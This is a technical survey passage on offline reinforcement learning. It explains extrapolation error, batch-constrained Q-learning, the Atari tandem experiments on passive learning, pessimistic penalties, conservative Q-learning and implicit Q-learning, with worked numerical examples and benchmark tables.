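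Actions missing from the data can also lead to bad choices when the training targets are right. Fujimoto and colleagues give an example with two states and two actions, in which the data contain only the best action in each state. The learner uses an older method that estimates an action's value by averaging over records of the same action in nearby states. Its targets use only recorded actions, and at γ = 0.9 it correctly learns values of 5.26 for the second action in the first state and 4.74 for the first action in the second state. But each action has only one record to average, so the learner gives that action the same value in both states. The agent therefore picks the second action everywhere, gets stuck in the second state and collects no further reward.

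### The problem that Q-learning solves instead

For a table of values, Fujimoto and colleagues worked out exactly what Q-learning learns from a fixed dataset. Their Theorem 1 describes an altered decision problem with the same states and actions as the real one, and two changes:

- If a pair is in the data, each next state follows it as often as it did in the records.
- If a pair is not in the data, taking it ends the episode and pays a reward equal to the pair's initial value estimate.

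Q-learning on the dataset converges to the optimal values of this altered problem. Sampling repeatedly from the dataset is the same as sampling from the altered problem, so the classical convergence theorem applies. The estimate for an unseen state-action pair never changes, just as if the pair gave a reward equal to that estimate and ended the episode.

In the torque example, a table that starts full torque at 0 gives the right answer, because the altered problem gives no reward for choosing it. If the table starts it at 50, the altered problem gives a reward of 50 for full torque. Half torque then gets a value of 1 + 0.9 × 50 = 46, and no torque gets 45. Both values are correct for the altered problem but far too high for the real one. Any starting value above 10 makes these estimates too high. A neural network is harder to analyse, because each update can change its estimate for the unseen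 action, and so change the reward in the altered problem. *Frictional Q-Learning* (2025) still uses this construction to define extrapolation error.

The first change matters when outcomes are random. Suppose an action makes the robot fall one time in ten. If the data contain five records of that action, there is a 59% chance that none of them includes a fall, in which case the action never causes a fall in the altered problem. If landing is worth 10 and falling 0, with no immediate reward and a discount factor γ of 0.9, the learner values the action at 9 instead of 8.1. Fujimoto and colleagues show that the error at any pair is the error caused by wrong transition probabilities there plus γ times the average error at the pairs that follow. This has the same form as the value-error formula, with wrong probabilities in place of Bellman errors.

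"Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration" lists a third source of error besides missing state-action pairs and wrong transition probabilities. A network trained on uniformly sampled data fits the common pairs best, but the policy may depend on rarer ones. Reweighting the data, as DisCor does, can reduce only this third kind of error.

### Restricting the choice to recorded actions

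The remedy for a table is to take the maximum only over actions that the data contain for that state:

new Q(s, a) = (1 − α) × old Q(s, a) + α × [r + γ × max over recorded a′ of Q(s′, a′)]

In the torque example this leaves out full torque, and the learner finds 10 and 9 whatever the initial estimate was.

Fujimoto and colleagues call a policy batch-constrained if it only ever reaches state-action pairs recorded in the data. They prove that when taking an action in a given state always has the same result, a learner can evaluate a policy without error under every possible reward function if and only if the policy is batch-constrained. One record of each pair is enough. For learning a policy, they also require the data to be coherent, meaning that it includes an action from every next state unless the episode ends there. Complete episodes meet this condition. With coherent data, their restricted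 version of Q-learning converges to the best batch-constrained policy.

From any state in the data, that policy does at least as well as the one that gathered the data. It can also do better by joining the good parts of different episodes, as the learner did with the corridor walks. But it can't discover an action that nobody took, so if the best action is missing from the data, the guarantee covers only the best of the actions that were taken.

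The guarantee does not hold when outcomes are random and data is finite. An action that usually fails but succeeded in its only recorded attempt looks reliable, and restricting the learner to recorded actions does not exclude it.

### Batch-constrained deep Q-learning

On Hopper, the rule requiring exact matches to the data is useless, because the same state and torques almost never occur twice. Batch-constrained deep Q-learning (BCQ) therefore searches for actions that resemble those in the data.

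BCQ starts with a variational autoencoder, a generative network that learns to produce actions like those recorded in similar states. One half of the network compresses a recorded action into a few numbers, with some randomness, and the other half reconstructs the action from those numbers and the state. After training, the second half can turn random numbers and a state into a plausible action. BCQ generates ten such actions for each state.

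Ten samples may miss a slightly better action nearby, so a second network adjusts each sampled action, within a small fixed limit, to raise its estimated value. This limit and the number of samples determine how far the learner's actions can differ from those in the data. BCQ only imitates the data when it uses one sample and no adjustment, and it becomes ordinary Q-learning when both are unlimited. When Fujimoto and colleagues raised the adjustment limit when training on expert data, returns fell and the value estimates became less stable, as expected if unseen actions cause the errors.

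BCQ also trains two critics and combines their estimates for each candidate action, weighting the lower by 0.75 and the higher by 0.25. The target uses the candidate with the highest combined value. If the critics give one action 9 and 15, and another 11 and 11, the first has the higher average (12 versus 11) but the lower combined value (10.5 versus 11), so the target uses the second. The critics' estimates tend to differ where data are thin, so this weighting steers the policy towards states that the data cover.

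Fujimoto and colleagues also tested using only the disagreement between critics. They trained four or ten critics on expert data and had the policy choose the actions on which the critics agreed most. The value estimates became stable, but the policy still strayed from the expert's actions and did worse than BCQ.

### Results in 2018 and 2019

On Hopper and two other simulated robots, BCQ matched or beat the data-gathering policy on all three kinds of dataset, and its value estimates stayed stable. Plain imitation beat BCQ only on the expert data. A fourth dataset held 100,000 transitions from an expert that acted at random 30% of the time and had noise on its other actions. BCQ did much better than this noisy expert, but imitation and ordinary reinforcement learning did poorly. BCQ was somewhat fragile. With slightly different settings, some concurrent runs on HalfCheetah became unstable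 after 750,000 updates.

*D4RL* (Fu, Nachum and colleagues, 2020) measures the gains on standard datasets. A random policy scores 0 and an expert scores 100. The "medium" data come from a partly trained agent, "medium-replay" is everything that agent experienced up to that point, and "medium-expert" is half expert data. The unrestricted learner in the table is SAC, the method from the DisCor experiments, trained here only on the fixed data.

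| Hopper dataset | Unrestricted SAC | Imitation | BCQ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medium | 0.8 | 29.0 | 54.5 |
| Medium-replay | 3.5 | 11.8 | 33.1 |
| Medium-expert | 1.6 | 111.9 | 110.9 |

Unrestricted SAC did barely better than random on data from which imitation reached expert level. BCQ clearly beat imitation on the first dataset and roughly matched it on the last. Its result on the middle dataset, medium-replay, is less certain. *d3rlpy* (2021), which describes a software library, reports that the library's own version of BCQ scored 52.5 and 111.5 on the first and last datasets but only 16.1 on medium-replay.

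Agarwal, Schuurmans and Norouzi (2019), in *An Optimistic Perspective on Offline Reinforcement Learning*, disputed how general the failure is. They repeated the final-buffer experiment on three simulated robots and added TD3, an improved form of DDPG that computes its targets from the lower of two critics' estimates. TD3 was not restricted to recorded actions, yet it clearly beat the agent that had gathered the data and did about as well as BCQ. They suggested that extrapolation error may explain the failure only for weak learners such as DDPG.

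Their result shows that a better learner can cope with a large and varied dataset. But they did not repeat the concurrent or imitation experiments, where the data are narrower, and SAC still failed on Fu and colleagues' datasets even though it is a stronger learner than DDPG. Both the variety of the data and the choice of learner seem to matter.

Fujimoto, Conti and colleagues adapted BCQ to Atari games in *Benchmarking Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2019). Atari games have a short list of actions, so this version needs no sampling. It estimates how likely the data-gathering policy is to take each action, and excludes any action less than 30% as likely as the most likely one. It beat every other method they tested on nine games, but in most of them it only matched the data-gathering agent without its random noise. They describe this as closer to robust imitation than to true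 reinforcement learning.

### Hopper in 2025 and 2026

Learners can now reach or pass expert level on several of these datasets without acting. *Fast and Highly Expressive Policy Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Nguyen, Ton and colleagues, 2026) introduces BFQ, which turns random noise into an action in a single step. *Regularized Offline Policy Optimization with Posterior Hybrid Bayesian Belief* (2026) describes PhyB, which learns a large pool of models of the environment from the data. In each round of training, it draws ten of these models and relies on the five that predict the lowest values.

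| Hopper dataset | Imitation | BFQ | PhyB |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medium | 52.9 | 103.5 | 109.4 |
| Medium-replay | 19.7 | 102.1 | 110.7 |
| Medium-expert | 67.2 | 110.5 | 116.5 |

These scores are not directly comparable with those from 2020. Imitation's score rose from 29.0 to 52.9 on medium data and fell from 111.9 to 67.2 on medium-expert data, probably in part because later papers use revised versions of the datasets. Imitation still scores far below the best methods. PhyB also scores 118.9 on pure expert data and 111.0 on an agent's full training history. These two datasets are the most similar to those in the 2018 imitation and final-buffer experiments.

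Both methods keep the learner from relying on its value estimates for unfamiliar actions. BFQ's training objective rewards imitating the data as well as high estimated value, and PhyB uses low predictions where its models disagree. Conservative and implicit Q-learning, covered in a later section, also address this problem.

Better methods have not made up for data that lack good behaviour. On Hopper data from a random policy, PhyB scores 33.9, and the best of the ten methods in the same comparison averages 38.1. Gathering new data can help a great deal when an agent has only partly learned the task. In *Information-Directed Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning* (2026), agents trained on medium data scored 51.2, and then 113.2 after gathering their own data.

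## Atari agents that learn from another agent's play

On Hopper, an agent trained on another agent's transitions did far worse than the agent that had collected them. Ostrovski, Castro and Dabney (2021), in *The Difficulty of Passive Learning in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, repeated this comparison on Atari games and varied one part of it at a time to find the cause. They took the idea from a 1963 psychology experiment by Held and Hein. Held and Hein coupled two young animals so that both saw the same things but only one controlled where the pair moved, and only that one developed adequate vision.

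### Two agents, one stream of data

Both Atari agents use Double DQN, a version of the deep Q-network that splits the training target between two networks to limit overestimation. The current network picks the next action, and an older copy supplies its value:

target = r + γ × Q_old(s′, a′), where a′ has the highest current Q(s′, a′)

The active agent plays and keeps its latest million transitions in a replay buffer. At each update, both agents train on the same batch from that buffer. They differ only in their random starting weights. The passive agent plays only in tests, which add nothing to the buffer. A run lasts 200 million steps, with a test of both agents after every million.

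Ostrovski and colleagues ran this tandem experiment on 57 Atari games, three times each. The passive agent generally failed to learn from the same data its partner learned from. The same happened on small control tasks, on simplified Atari games and with a larger agent that has a memory. Pong was an exception. It has only three actions, and in many states a wrong choice does no lasting harm.

The two networks gave similar values to the actions that the active agent preferred, but their values for other actions agreed less. On average across the games, the agents preferred different actions in more than 75% of the states in the buffer after 100 million steps. In about 12 of the 57 games, the passive agent also strongly overestimated some values, and the overestimation grew during training.

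The data contain little about the actions that the active agent avoids. Suppose it acts at random 1% of the time in a game with 18 actions. Each action it avoids then makes up about one record in 1,800. That is about 560 of the million records in the buffer, spread over every situation in the game.

Ostrovski and colleagues considered three causes, which could act together: the passive agent bootstraps from its own poor estimates, it has too little data on some actions, and its network generalises wrongly to those actions.

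### Borrowed targets

The test of bootstrapping used the active agent's networks to supply part or all of the passive agent's targets. Like most of the other tests, it used four games: Breakout, Pong, Seaquest and Space Invaders.

| Agent that picks the next action | Agent that values it | Passive agent's values, compared with the active agent's |
|---|---|---|
| Passive | Passive | Too high |
| Passive | Active | About the same |
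| Active | Passive | Too low |
| Active | Active | About the same |

In the last row, both agents trained towards the same targets, which were good enough for the active agent to learn the game. The overestimation disappeared, but the gap in scores shrank only a little. The passive agent still failed in all but the easiest games.

In another test, Ostrovski and colleagues trained the passive agent to reproduce the active network's values for every action in each recorded state, including actions the active agent had not taken. This greatly reduced the gap and closed it in some games, which suggests that the passive agent mainly lacked information about untaken actions. Where a gap remained, the errors may have come from states outside the data.

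### More varied data

If rare actions are the problem, a more random active agent should provide better data, and Ostrovski and colleagues found that it did. Randomness also lowers the active agent's score, so they measured the passive agent's score as a fraction of the active agent's. This fraction rose substantially with a more random active agent. It did not rise when the game itself randomly repeated the previous action, which makes outcomes less predictable but adds few records of actions the agent avoids.

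Ostrovski and colleagues also let the passive agent sample from a longer history, while the active agent kept using its latest million transitions. This mostly delayed the passive agent's decline. Agarwal and colleagues had found that unrestricted learners could do well on fixed Atari data, but their data covered an entire training run. Ostrovski and colleagues think dataset size explains the different results.

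Extra updates on the same data made the passive agent worse, so too little training did not cause the gap between the two agents. A better optimiser, the method that adjusts the network's weights, improved both agents but did not change the gap.

### Copies with identical weights

In the tandem experiment, the agents start from different weights, and training might magnify that difference. Ostrovski and colleagues removed the initial difference in a variant called the forked tandem. They trained one agent normally, copied it, and froze the original. The original kept playing, and the copy trained on the resulting data. At the fork, both agents had the same policy, so the copy played as well as the original and all its new data came from its own current policy.

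In all but the easiest games, the copy's performance fell rapidly. It fell more slowly when the copy trained on the original's last million transitions before the fork, which contained more varied actions because they came from many successive versions of the agent. The copy also kept its skill better when the frozen agent acted more randomly.

Ostrovski and colleagues then replaced Q-learning with two methods that estimate the value of the frozen policy. SARSA bootstraps from the next action in the record instead of the action with the highest estimated value, and Monte Carlo regression does not bootstrap. With both methods, prediction error on the data fell as expected, but an agent that chose actions by the learned values collapsed just as badly. When the Monte Carlo learner started from fresh weights instead of copied ones, it never played better than a random agent.

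A small example shows how predictions can be good and decisions bad. In some state, the usual action is worth 10 and makes up 99% of the records, and another action is worth 4 and makes up the other 1%. Compare two sets of estimates:

| | Usual action | Rare action | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| True value | 10 | 4 | – |
| Estimates A | 10.7 | 4.7 | 0.49 |
| Estimates B | 10 | 11 | 0.49 |

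The errors are equal, but an agent using estimates B always picks the worse action. A look-up table would correct the estimate of 11 after enough records of the rare action, but in a network with shared parameters the error can remain no matter how long training lasts.

### The network's part in the failure

On small control tasks, the performance gap between the active and passive agents was smaller with wider networks and larger with deeper ones. On Atari, Ostrovski and colleagues had the two agents share the lower layers of a five-layer network. Only the active agent's updates could change these shared layers. The passive agent did better as more layers were shared, and it matched the active agent when it trained only the final, linear layer.

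They take this as a hint that the network's freedom to generalise is part of the problem. But the shared layers also gave the passive agent features that the active agent had learned by playing. The result doesn't show that linear value functions are safe on fixed data, and Wang and colleagues' lower bounds show that they sometimes aren't.

### Bootstrapping as cause or amplifier

Ostrovski and colleagues conclude that bootstrapping amplifies the failure but does not cause it. Their best evidence is the Monte Carlo experiment, which uses targets that contain no estimates and so shows that an agent can fail without bootstrapping. It does not show whether bootstrapping can also cause failure by itself, a question that other experiments address.

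*Stabilizing Off-Policy Q-Learning via Bootstrapping Error Reduction* (Kumar, Tucker and Fu, 2019) identified bootstrapping from actions outside the data as a key source of instability, with errors that accumulate from one Bellman update to the next. This explains why overestimation kept growing in some games and why borrowed target values removed it, but it doesn't explain why the passive agent still played badly without the overestimation, or the collapse after Monte Carlo training.

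Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues (2021), in *DR3*, found a subtler effect of bootstrapping. They trained value networks on 1% of the recorded play from two Atari games and examined the features in the last hidden layer. When the targets used actions that were not in the records, the features of successive state-action pairs became more and more aligned, even though the average value had settled. With SARSA and Monte Carlo regression, the features stayed stable. This could help explain why extra updates hurt the passive agent. Stable features don't rule out the collapse of the SARSA copies, because a network can have them and still rank a rare action too high. Kumar and colleagues compared features and average values, whereas Ostrovski and colleagues measured how well the agent played.

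Repeated bootstrapping was clearly harmful in the experiments Brandfonbrener, Whitney and colleagues reported in *Offline RL Without Off-Policy Evaluation* (2021). Their one-step method estimates the values of the policy that gathered the data, improves that policy once while keeping it close to the data, and stops. They compared it with a multi-step version, which repeats the whole cycle, and an iterative version, which alternates small updates to the values and the policy.

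| Dataset | One-step | Multi-step | Iterative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, medium | 83.3 | 53.0 | 54.2 |
| Walker2d, medium | 85.6 | 75.9 | 75.4 |
| HalfCheetah, random | 6.9 | 13.7 | 16.3 |

Brandfonbrener and colleagues attribute the losses on medium data to distribution shift and to overestimates that carry over from each round to the next. Repeated rounds can help when the data cover a wide range of actions, as the random HalfCheetah data do.

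Like the SARSA copies, the one-step method uses the values of the data-gathering policy, but it also keeps the new policy close to the data. *Regularized Behavior Value Estimation* (2021) drops that limit and proposes learning the data-gathering policy's values, then taking the action with the highest value. Brandfonbrener and colleagues report that this method beat earlier ones on Atari. A likely reason is that its Atari data came from whole training runs and were much more varied than one frozen agent's play. The full method also includes a regulariser, a penalty that restrains the estimates, which may have helped.

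*Horizon Reduction Makes RL Scalable* (2025) provides the best evidence that bootstrapping can cause failure by itself. Park, Frans and colleagues built a combination lock, a chain of up to 4,096 states with two actions in each. The correct action moves the agent forward, and the wrong one sends it back to the start. The data covered the chain evenly, so no action was rare. They compared ordinary one-step targets with targets that add up 64 recorded rewards before bootstrapping. Both learners came about equally close to their targets, but the one-step learner's errors against the true values were much larger and grew with distance from the goal.

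The task has no discounting, so errors don't shrink as they propagate back to the start of the chain. If every target adds an error of 0.1 in the same direction, the errors from 4,096 one-step targets add up to about 410 at the start, while those from 64 longer targets add up to 6.4. Larger networks and lower learning rates helped little. Longer targets also improved results on many of Park and colleagues' simulated robot tasks, which had up to a billion transitions, although no method mastered all four tasks.

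Bootstrapping can't explain the Monte Carlo collapse, so the conclusion that it is only an amplifier fits the Atari experiments. That conclusion doesn't fit every long task, because rare actions can't explain the combination lock. Longer targets also have a drawback, since *Horizon Reduction as Information Loss in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows that shortening the horizon can discard the information needed to identify the best policy.

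When values grow without limit, bootstrapping and generalisation act together. *Understanding, Predicting and Better Resolving Q-Value Divergence in Offline-RL* (2023) traces the growth to how a network links recorded inputs to distant, unrecorded ones, much as one parameter linked the estimates w and 2w. Layer normalisation weakens this link and made training stable on a Walker2d dataset. *Is One Step Enough for Offline Policy Improvement?* (Choi, Cho and Hong, 2026) also attributes the problem to extrapolation combined with bootstrapping.

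### How a policy changes its own test data

A game-playing agent's mistake changes which states it reaches next, whereas an image classifier's mistake has no effect on the next image. If an agent makes a serious mistake in 1% of the states that its training data cover well, it has a 63% chance of making at least one within 100 steps. That mistake may lead it to states that the data hardly cover, where its estimates are worse and further mistakes are more likely.

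The forked tandem shows how quickly this happens. The frozen agent's data match the policy the copy is evaluating almost perfectly, so the concentrability coefficient for that policy is close to 1. But the copy then acts on its own estimates, which gives a different policy. If, as before, the frozen agent takes each action it avoids once in 1,800 visits, it reaches a situation that requires two such actions in a row about once in 3.2 million tries, so a buffer of a million transitions probably contains no record of it. Ostrovski and colleagues therefore argue that the data need to overlap with the behaviour of the learned policy, which nobody knows in advance.

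They distinguish this test-time drift from the divergence in Baird's counterexample, which happens during training and depends on bootstrapping. The drift happens when the agent acts, and small errors in its value estimates are enough to start it.

In *Is Value Learning Really the Main Bottleneck in Offline RL?*, Park, Frans and colleagues (2024) looked for drift on six simulated tasks, including mazes and tasks for a robot hand. They measured an agent's error, meaning how far its actions were from an expert's, in three sets of states: the training data, held-out data from the same source, and the states the agent itself reached. When the agent then collected new data and continued learning, its error on many of the tasks fell in the states it reached but stayed flat in the other two sets. The error in the states it reached was also the best predictor of its score.

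These agents used implicit Q-learning, which keeps unrecorded actions out of the targets, so drift can limit an agent even without errors from those actions. Distance from an expert is an imperfect measure, since a different action may be just as good. But results from a maze task and a pen-turning task support the same conclusion. Agents there generally learned more from an expert with noise added to its actions, because the noise took the expert through a wider range of states.

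### Mixing in the agent's own data

If an agent fails because it never sees the results of its own choices, training on some of its own play should help. In one of Ostrovski and colleagues' tests, both agents played and filled separate buffers, and the passive agent trained on a mixture of the two. The gap between the agents shrank substantially when 10% to 20% of the mixture came from the passive agent's own play, and it disappeared when half did. Its own play lets the agent correct its estimates for actions it overrates, and adds data about the states those actions lead to.

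In a similar test on 55 Atari games, Lin, D'Oro and colleagues (2024), in *The Curse of Diversity in Ensemble-Based Exploration*, found that the passive agent still did much worse than the active one when it played 10% of the episodes. Both agents trained on the same batches from one shared buffer. This is consistent with the earlier result, because a gap can shrink substantially and still be large. The difference in buffers may also matter. If the passive agent's separate buffer in the earlier test held a million transitions, as the standard one does, it contained about ten times as much of the agent's own play as a 10% share of one buffer.

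The shared buffer also lets Lin and colleagues separate the effect of coverage from the effect of how well the data match the policy. Both agents had the same data, so the passive agent must have done worse because the data matched its own policy poorly. Lin and colleagues found the same weakness in groups of ten agents that explored separately and pooled their data, each supplying a tenth. On most of the games, the individual agents did worse than one agent trained alone, although a vote among the ten often made up for the loss. The individual agents still did better than the passive agent, probably because ten different policies covered more of the game. Larger buffers removed much of the loss on two simulated robots but generally not on the four Atari games tested.

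Chen, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Offline vs. Online Learning in Model-based RL*, repeated the tandem experiment with DreamerV3, which learns a model of its environment and trains its policy on imagined play inside that model. Across 31 tasks, agents that learned from another agent's data usually did worse, although some learned faster because their data included successful episodes from the start. In a simple maze, the places on the active agent's route appeared in its training data a median of 650 times. The tandem agent had the same data but wandered into other parts of the maze, and the median for places on its route was 37.

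Sharing the active agent's model at every step nearly closed the gap on a hopping task but left a large gap on a four-legged robot, so errors in the model were only part of the problem. Training on the second half of the active agent's history, when it was already skilled, gave worse results than training on all of it. This fits the idea that skilled play includes too few mistakes.

The offline agents generally caught up with the active one when given 10% of their own data, added at regular intervals. Chen and colleagues then tried collecting new data only when the model's error on the agent's own episodes exceeded 1.35 times its error on the stored ones. This achieved similar performance with an average of 5.67% of the agent's own data, ranging from 0.5% on a simplified Space Invaders to 9.8% on a robot-arm task. These figures include only the data added for training, and the rule also requires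 regular test episodes in the real environment.

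## Cautious value estimates

The Atari agents recovered when part of their training data came from their own play. A learner with a fixed dataset can't gather such data, but it can lower the estimates that rest on few records to avoid acting on them. Researchers call this approach pessimism.

### A penalty for thin data

Suppose a hospital's records cover two treatments for the same condition. The first helped 60% of 10,000 patients, and the second helped three of the four patients who received it. The second has the higher success rate, but a treatment that helps only half of patients would still help at least three of the first four 31% of the time.

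A cautious learner subtracts a penalty that shrinks with the square root of the number of records, n. With a penalty of 1/√n, the choice comes out differently:

| Treatment | Records | Average | Penalty | Penalised estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 10,000 | 0.60 | 0.01 | 0.59 |
| Second | 4 | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| Second, if it had more records | 400 | 0.75 | 0.05 | 0.70 |

The penalty shrinks with the square root of the number of records because the typical error of an average shrinks at that rate. A hundred times as many records therefore cut the penalty to a tenth. If the second treatment still had the same average after 400 patients, the learner would choose it.

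The monograph by Chen and colleagues gives an example in which more data don't help a learner that ignores uncertainty. One action is worth 1 and another is worth 0, and each recorded reward includes noise with a standard deviation of 1. The data contain the worse action exactly once. A learner that picks the action with the higher average chooses wrongly at least 7.5% of the time, however many records it has of the better action. Chen and colleagues subtract a penalty of √(2 log(4A/δ)/n) from each average, where A is the number of actions, δ is the permitted chance of failure, and n is the number of records of that action. At δ = 0.05, the penalty for a single record is about 3.2. With plenty of records of the better action, the chance of a wrong choice then falls below one in 50,000.

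Their proof shows why this works. It assumes that the average for each action a is off by at most its penalty, b(a), which the formula makes very likely.

1. The penalised estimate of any action a is at least its true value minus 2b(a).
2. The learner picks the action with the highest penalised estimate, so that estimate is at least as high as the one for a.
3. The true value of the chosen action is at least its penalised estimate.

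The chosen action is therefore at most 2b(a) worse than a. This holds for every a at once, and the bound doesn't depend on how poorly the data cover the other actions. In the hospital example, if each average is within its penalty of the true value, the learner's choice is at most 0.02 worse than the first treatment.

### Carrying the penalty back through the Bellman equation

In a task with many steps, the learner applies the penalty in every update. For a table of values and rewards between 0 and 1, Chen and colleagues give the rule

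new Q(s, a) = max(0, r(s, a) + γ × average of V(s′) − b(s, a))

where the average is over the recorded next states and V(s′) is the highest current estimate in s′. An unrecorded pair gets a penalty larger than 1/(1 − γ), the highest possible value, so its estimate is zero. Each round still shrinks differences between tables by a factor of γ, so the estimates settle.

The simplest penalty is proportional to 1/((1 − γ)√n), because values can be as large as 1/(1 − γ). A tighter penalty also accounts for how much the values of the recorded next states vary. If an action always leads to states of about the same value, this penalty shrinks roughly as 1/n.

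In the corridor of three squares, suppose the penalties are 0.1 for the first two steps and 1 for the last, which has fewer records. The values of stepping forward are then 9 in square 3, 0.9 × 9 − 0.1 = 8 in square 2 and 0.9 × 8 − 0.1 = 7.1 in square 1, instead of 10, 9 and 8.1. If the last step had so few records that its penalty was 9, its value would be 1, and stepping forward from square 2 would be worth only 0.8. The side door, with a reward of 2 and a penalty of 0.1, would be worth 1.9, so the agent would leave by the door even though square 2 is well recorded. It would give up a true value of 9 for one of 2, because the penalty lowers the estimate for a route with few records even when that route is good.

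### What the data can guarantee

*The Role of Inherent Bellman Error in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Golowich and Moitra, 2024) describes the guarantee that pessimistic methods typically give: the learned policy does at least as well as any policy whose state-action pairs the data cover well, apart from an error that shrinks with more data. The reasoning is the same as for a single choice, repeated at every step. The loss relative to a policy depends on the penalties for the state-action pairs that policy visits, so sparse data elsewhere do not weaken the guarantee. Pessimistic methods therefore need only single-policy coverage, while ordinary fitted Q-iteration needs all-policy coverage.

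For a table with S states, Chen and colleagues show that the pessimistic rule with the sharper penalty comes within ε of the best policy if the number of recorded transitions is at least of the order

S × C / ((1 − γ)³ ε²)

Here C is the concentrability coefficient for the best policy, and the formula leaves out logarithmic factors. With 1,000 states, γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.5, it gives 8 million transitions when C = 2 and 800 million when C = 200. The learner doesn't need C as an input, and a matching lower bound shows that no method can do better in general. For a learner that can sample any state-action pair at will from a simulator, the number of actions replaces C in the formula. If C is close to 1 and there are 18 actions, learning from an expert's records therefore takes about one-eighteenth as many samples as sampling all pairs evenly.

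The guarantee becomes weaker when states share parameters. Liu and colleagues' example with actions u and v showed that covering the best policy may not be enough, even with Bellman completeness. Golowich and Moitra proved that this coverage is enough when the value function is linear and the Bellman update of every linear function is also linear. If the updates are only approximately linear, with an error of e, their algorithm's loss grows with √e, so an error of 0.01 can lead to a loss of about 0.1. They also proved that no offline algorithm can avoid the square root in general. An agent that gathers its own data can keep the loss proportional to e.

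No method can be guaranteed to match a better policy that the data don't cover. In Zanette's lower bound, a learner has a safe action worth ½ and can't tell whether an unrecorded action is worth 1 or 0, so it could lose ½ with either choice. Choosing at random doesn't solve the problem, because the average loss is still at least ¼ in one of the two cases. A pessimistic learner takes the safe action, so it always gets the ½ that the data support, even when the other action is worth 1.

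### Conservative Q-learning

Counting records is useless on Hopper, where almost every state occurs once. Kumar, Zhou and colleagues (2020), in *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, replaced the count with an extra term in the training objective. Conservative Q-learning (CQL) chooses Q to minimise

α × E[log Σ exp(Q(s, a′)) − Q(s, a)] + ½ × E[(Q(s, a) − y)²]

E is the average over recorded pairs (s, a), and the sum is over all actions a′ in the recorded state. The second term is the usual squared gap between the estimate and its target y, which is the reward plus the discounted value of the next action under the current policy. The first term is a new penalty, and α sets its strength. The logarithm of the sum of exponentials is a smooth version of the maximum, so minimising it lowers the highest estimates. Subtracting Q(s, a) raises the estimates for actions in the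 data.

In the robot example, the estimates for no torque, half torque and full torque are 9, 10 and 11, and the data contain no record of full torque. The smooth maximum pushes these estimates down with weights of 9%, 24% and 67%. If the other two actions each make up half of the data, the second part pushes each of them up with a weight of 50%. Together, the two parts push full torque down by 0.67, half torque up by 0.26 and no torque up by 0.41. The squared-gap term keeps the estimates for the two recorded actions near their targets, but it doesn't apply to full torque, which has no records, so that estimate keeps falling until it is no longer the highest.

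For a table, one can solve for the minimum exactly. In the version of CQL that pushes down the current policy's actions instead of the smooth maximum, it is

new Q(s, a) = y − α × (policy's share of a / data's share of a − 1)

Suppose α = 1 and the policy picks each of two actions half the time, while the data contain them in shares of 99% and 1%. The estimate for the rare action falls by 49, and the estimate for the common one rises by about 0.5. CQL can therefore overestimate individual actions, but the average over the policy's choices still falls by about 24. Kumar and colleagues prove that with a large enough α this average is at most the true value. An earlier form of their objective, without the term that raises estimates for actions in the data, keeps every estimate below the true value and is much more pessimistic.

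The penalty depends on shares of the data, so for a given α, ten records and ten million records with the same shares produce the same penalty. α therefore has to account for the amount of data, as √n did in the table. In the theorem, the smallest α that guarantees a lower bound shrinks as the data grow.

Kumar and colleagues compared estimated returns with achieved returns on the Hopper datasets. On medium data, CQL's average estimate was about 7 below the return its policy achieved, while the earlier form of the objective gave an estimate about 157 too low. They also tried the common alternative of training several critics and using the lowest estimate, which was still 885,000 too high with 20 critics.

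Adding CQL to SAC took about 20 lines of code. The scores below use the same scale as the earlier Hopper tables. In the AntMaze tasks, a four-legged robot has to reach a goal in a maze, and the datasets contain few or no good complete routes.

| Dataset, results from 2020 | Imitation | Best earlier offline method tested | CQL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, medium | 29.0 | 47.6 | 58.0 |
| Hopper, random and expert mixed | 10.1 | 11.1 | 110.5 |
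| AntMaze, medium maze | 0.0 | 0.0 | 61.2 |
| AntMaze, large maze | 0.0 | 0.0 | 15.8 |

CQL had its largest advantage on datasets that mixed good and bad behaviour, which are hard for methods that stay close to the average recorded action. On data from a single policy its advantage was small, and on some of those datasets an earlier method did slightly better. When trained on 1% of an Atari agent's recorded play, CQL scored 14,012 on Q*bert, against 384 for the best alternative, but with 10% of the play another method outscored it on two of the five games.

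### Implicit Q-learning

CQL still uses the critic to evaluate unrecorded actions and then corrects the estimates. *Offline Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Q-Learning* (Kostrikov, Nair and Levine, 2021) shows how to approximate the maximum value over recorded actions without evaluating any unrecorded ones.

Their tool is the expectile, a lopsided version of the average. The ordinary average of some numbers is the value m that minimises the sum of squared gaps. The expectile at level τ minimises the same sum, but gives a weight of τ to numbers above m and 1 − τ to numbers below it. At τ = 0.5 it is the average, and as τ approaches 1 it approaches the largest number. Suppose a state has two recorded actions with values of 9 and 10:

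| Level τ | Better action in half of the records | Better action in 1% of the records |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 9.50 | 9.01 |
| 0.9 | 9.90 | 9.08 |
| 0.99 | 9.99 | 9.50 |

The rarer a good action is, the higher τ has to be before the expectile reflects it.

Implicit Q-learning (IQL) trains a state-value network V alongside Q. Both objectives are averages over the recorded data:

- V minimises E[w × (Q(s, a) − V(s))²], where w is τ if Q(s, a) is above V(s) and 1 − τ if it is below.
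- Q minimises E[(r + γV(s′) − Q(s, a))²].

IQL uses separate Q and V networks to avoid mistaking lucky outcomes for good actions. If an action is equally likely to lead to a state worth 0 or a state worth 20, it is worth 10 before discounting. Taking an expectile at τ = 0.9 directly over those outcomes would give 18, as though the agent had some control over which state it reached. Q therefore averages over outcomes, and only V, which compares actions, uses the expectile.

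For the robot with three torques, suppose no torque and half torque appear equally often and γ = 0.9. At τ = 0.9, IQL converges to V = 9, with values of 8.1 for no torque and 9.1 for half torque. The true values are 9 and 10, so the estimates are a little low but in the right order. The critic's estimate for full torque never enters any target. At τ = 0.5, the estimates are 4.5 and 5.5, which are correct for the policy that gathered the data. Kostrikov and colleagues prove that as τ approaches 1, V approaches the best value achievable with recorded actions, which is also the aim of batch-constrained Q-learning.

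A third step extracts the policy by imitating the recorded actions, each weighted by exp(β(Q(s, a) − V(s))). At β = 3, half torque gets about 20 times the weight of no torque. This step doesn't query unrecorded actions either, and it doesn't affect the values.

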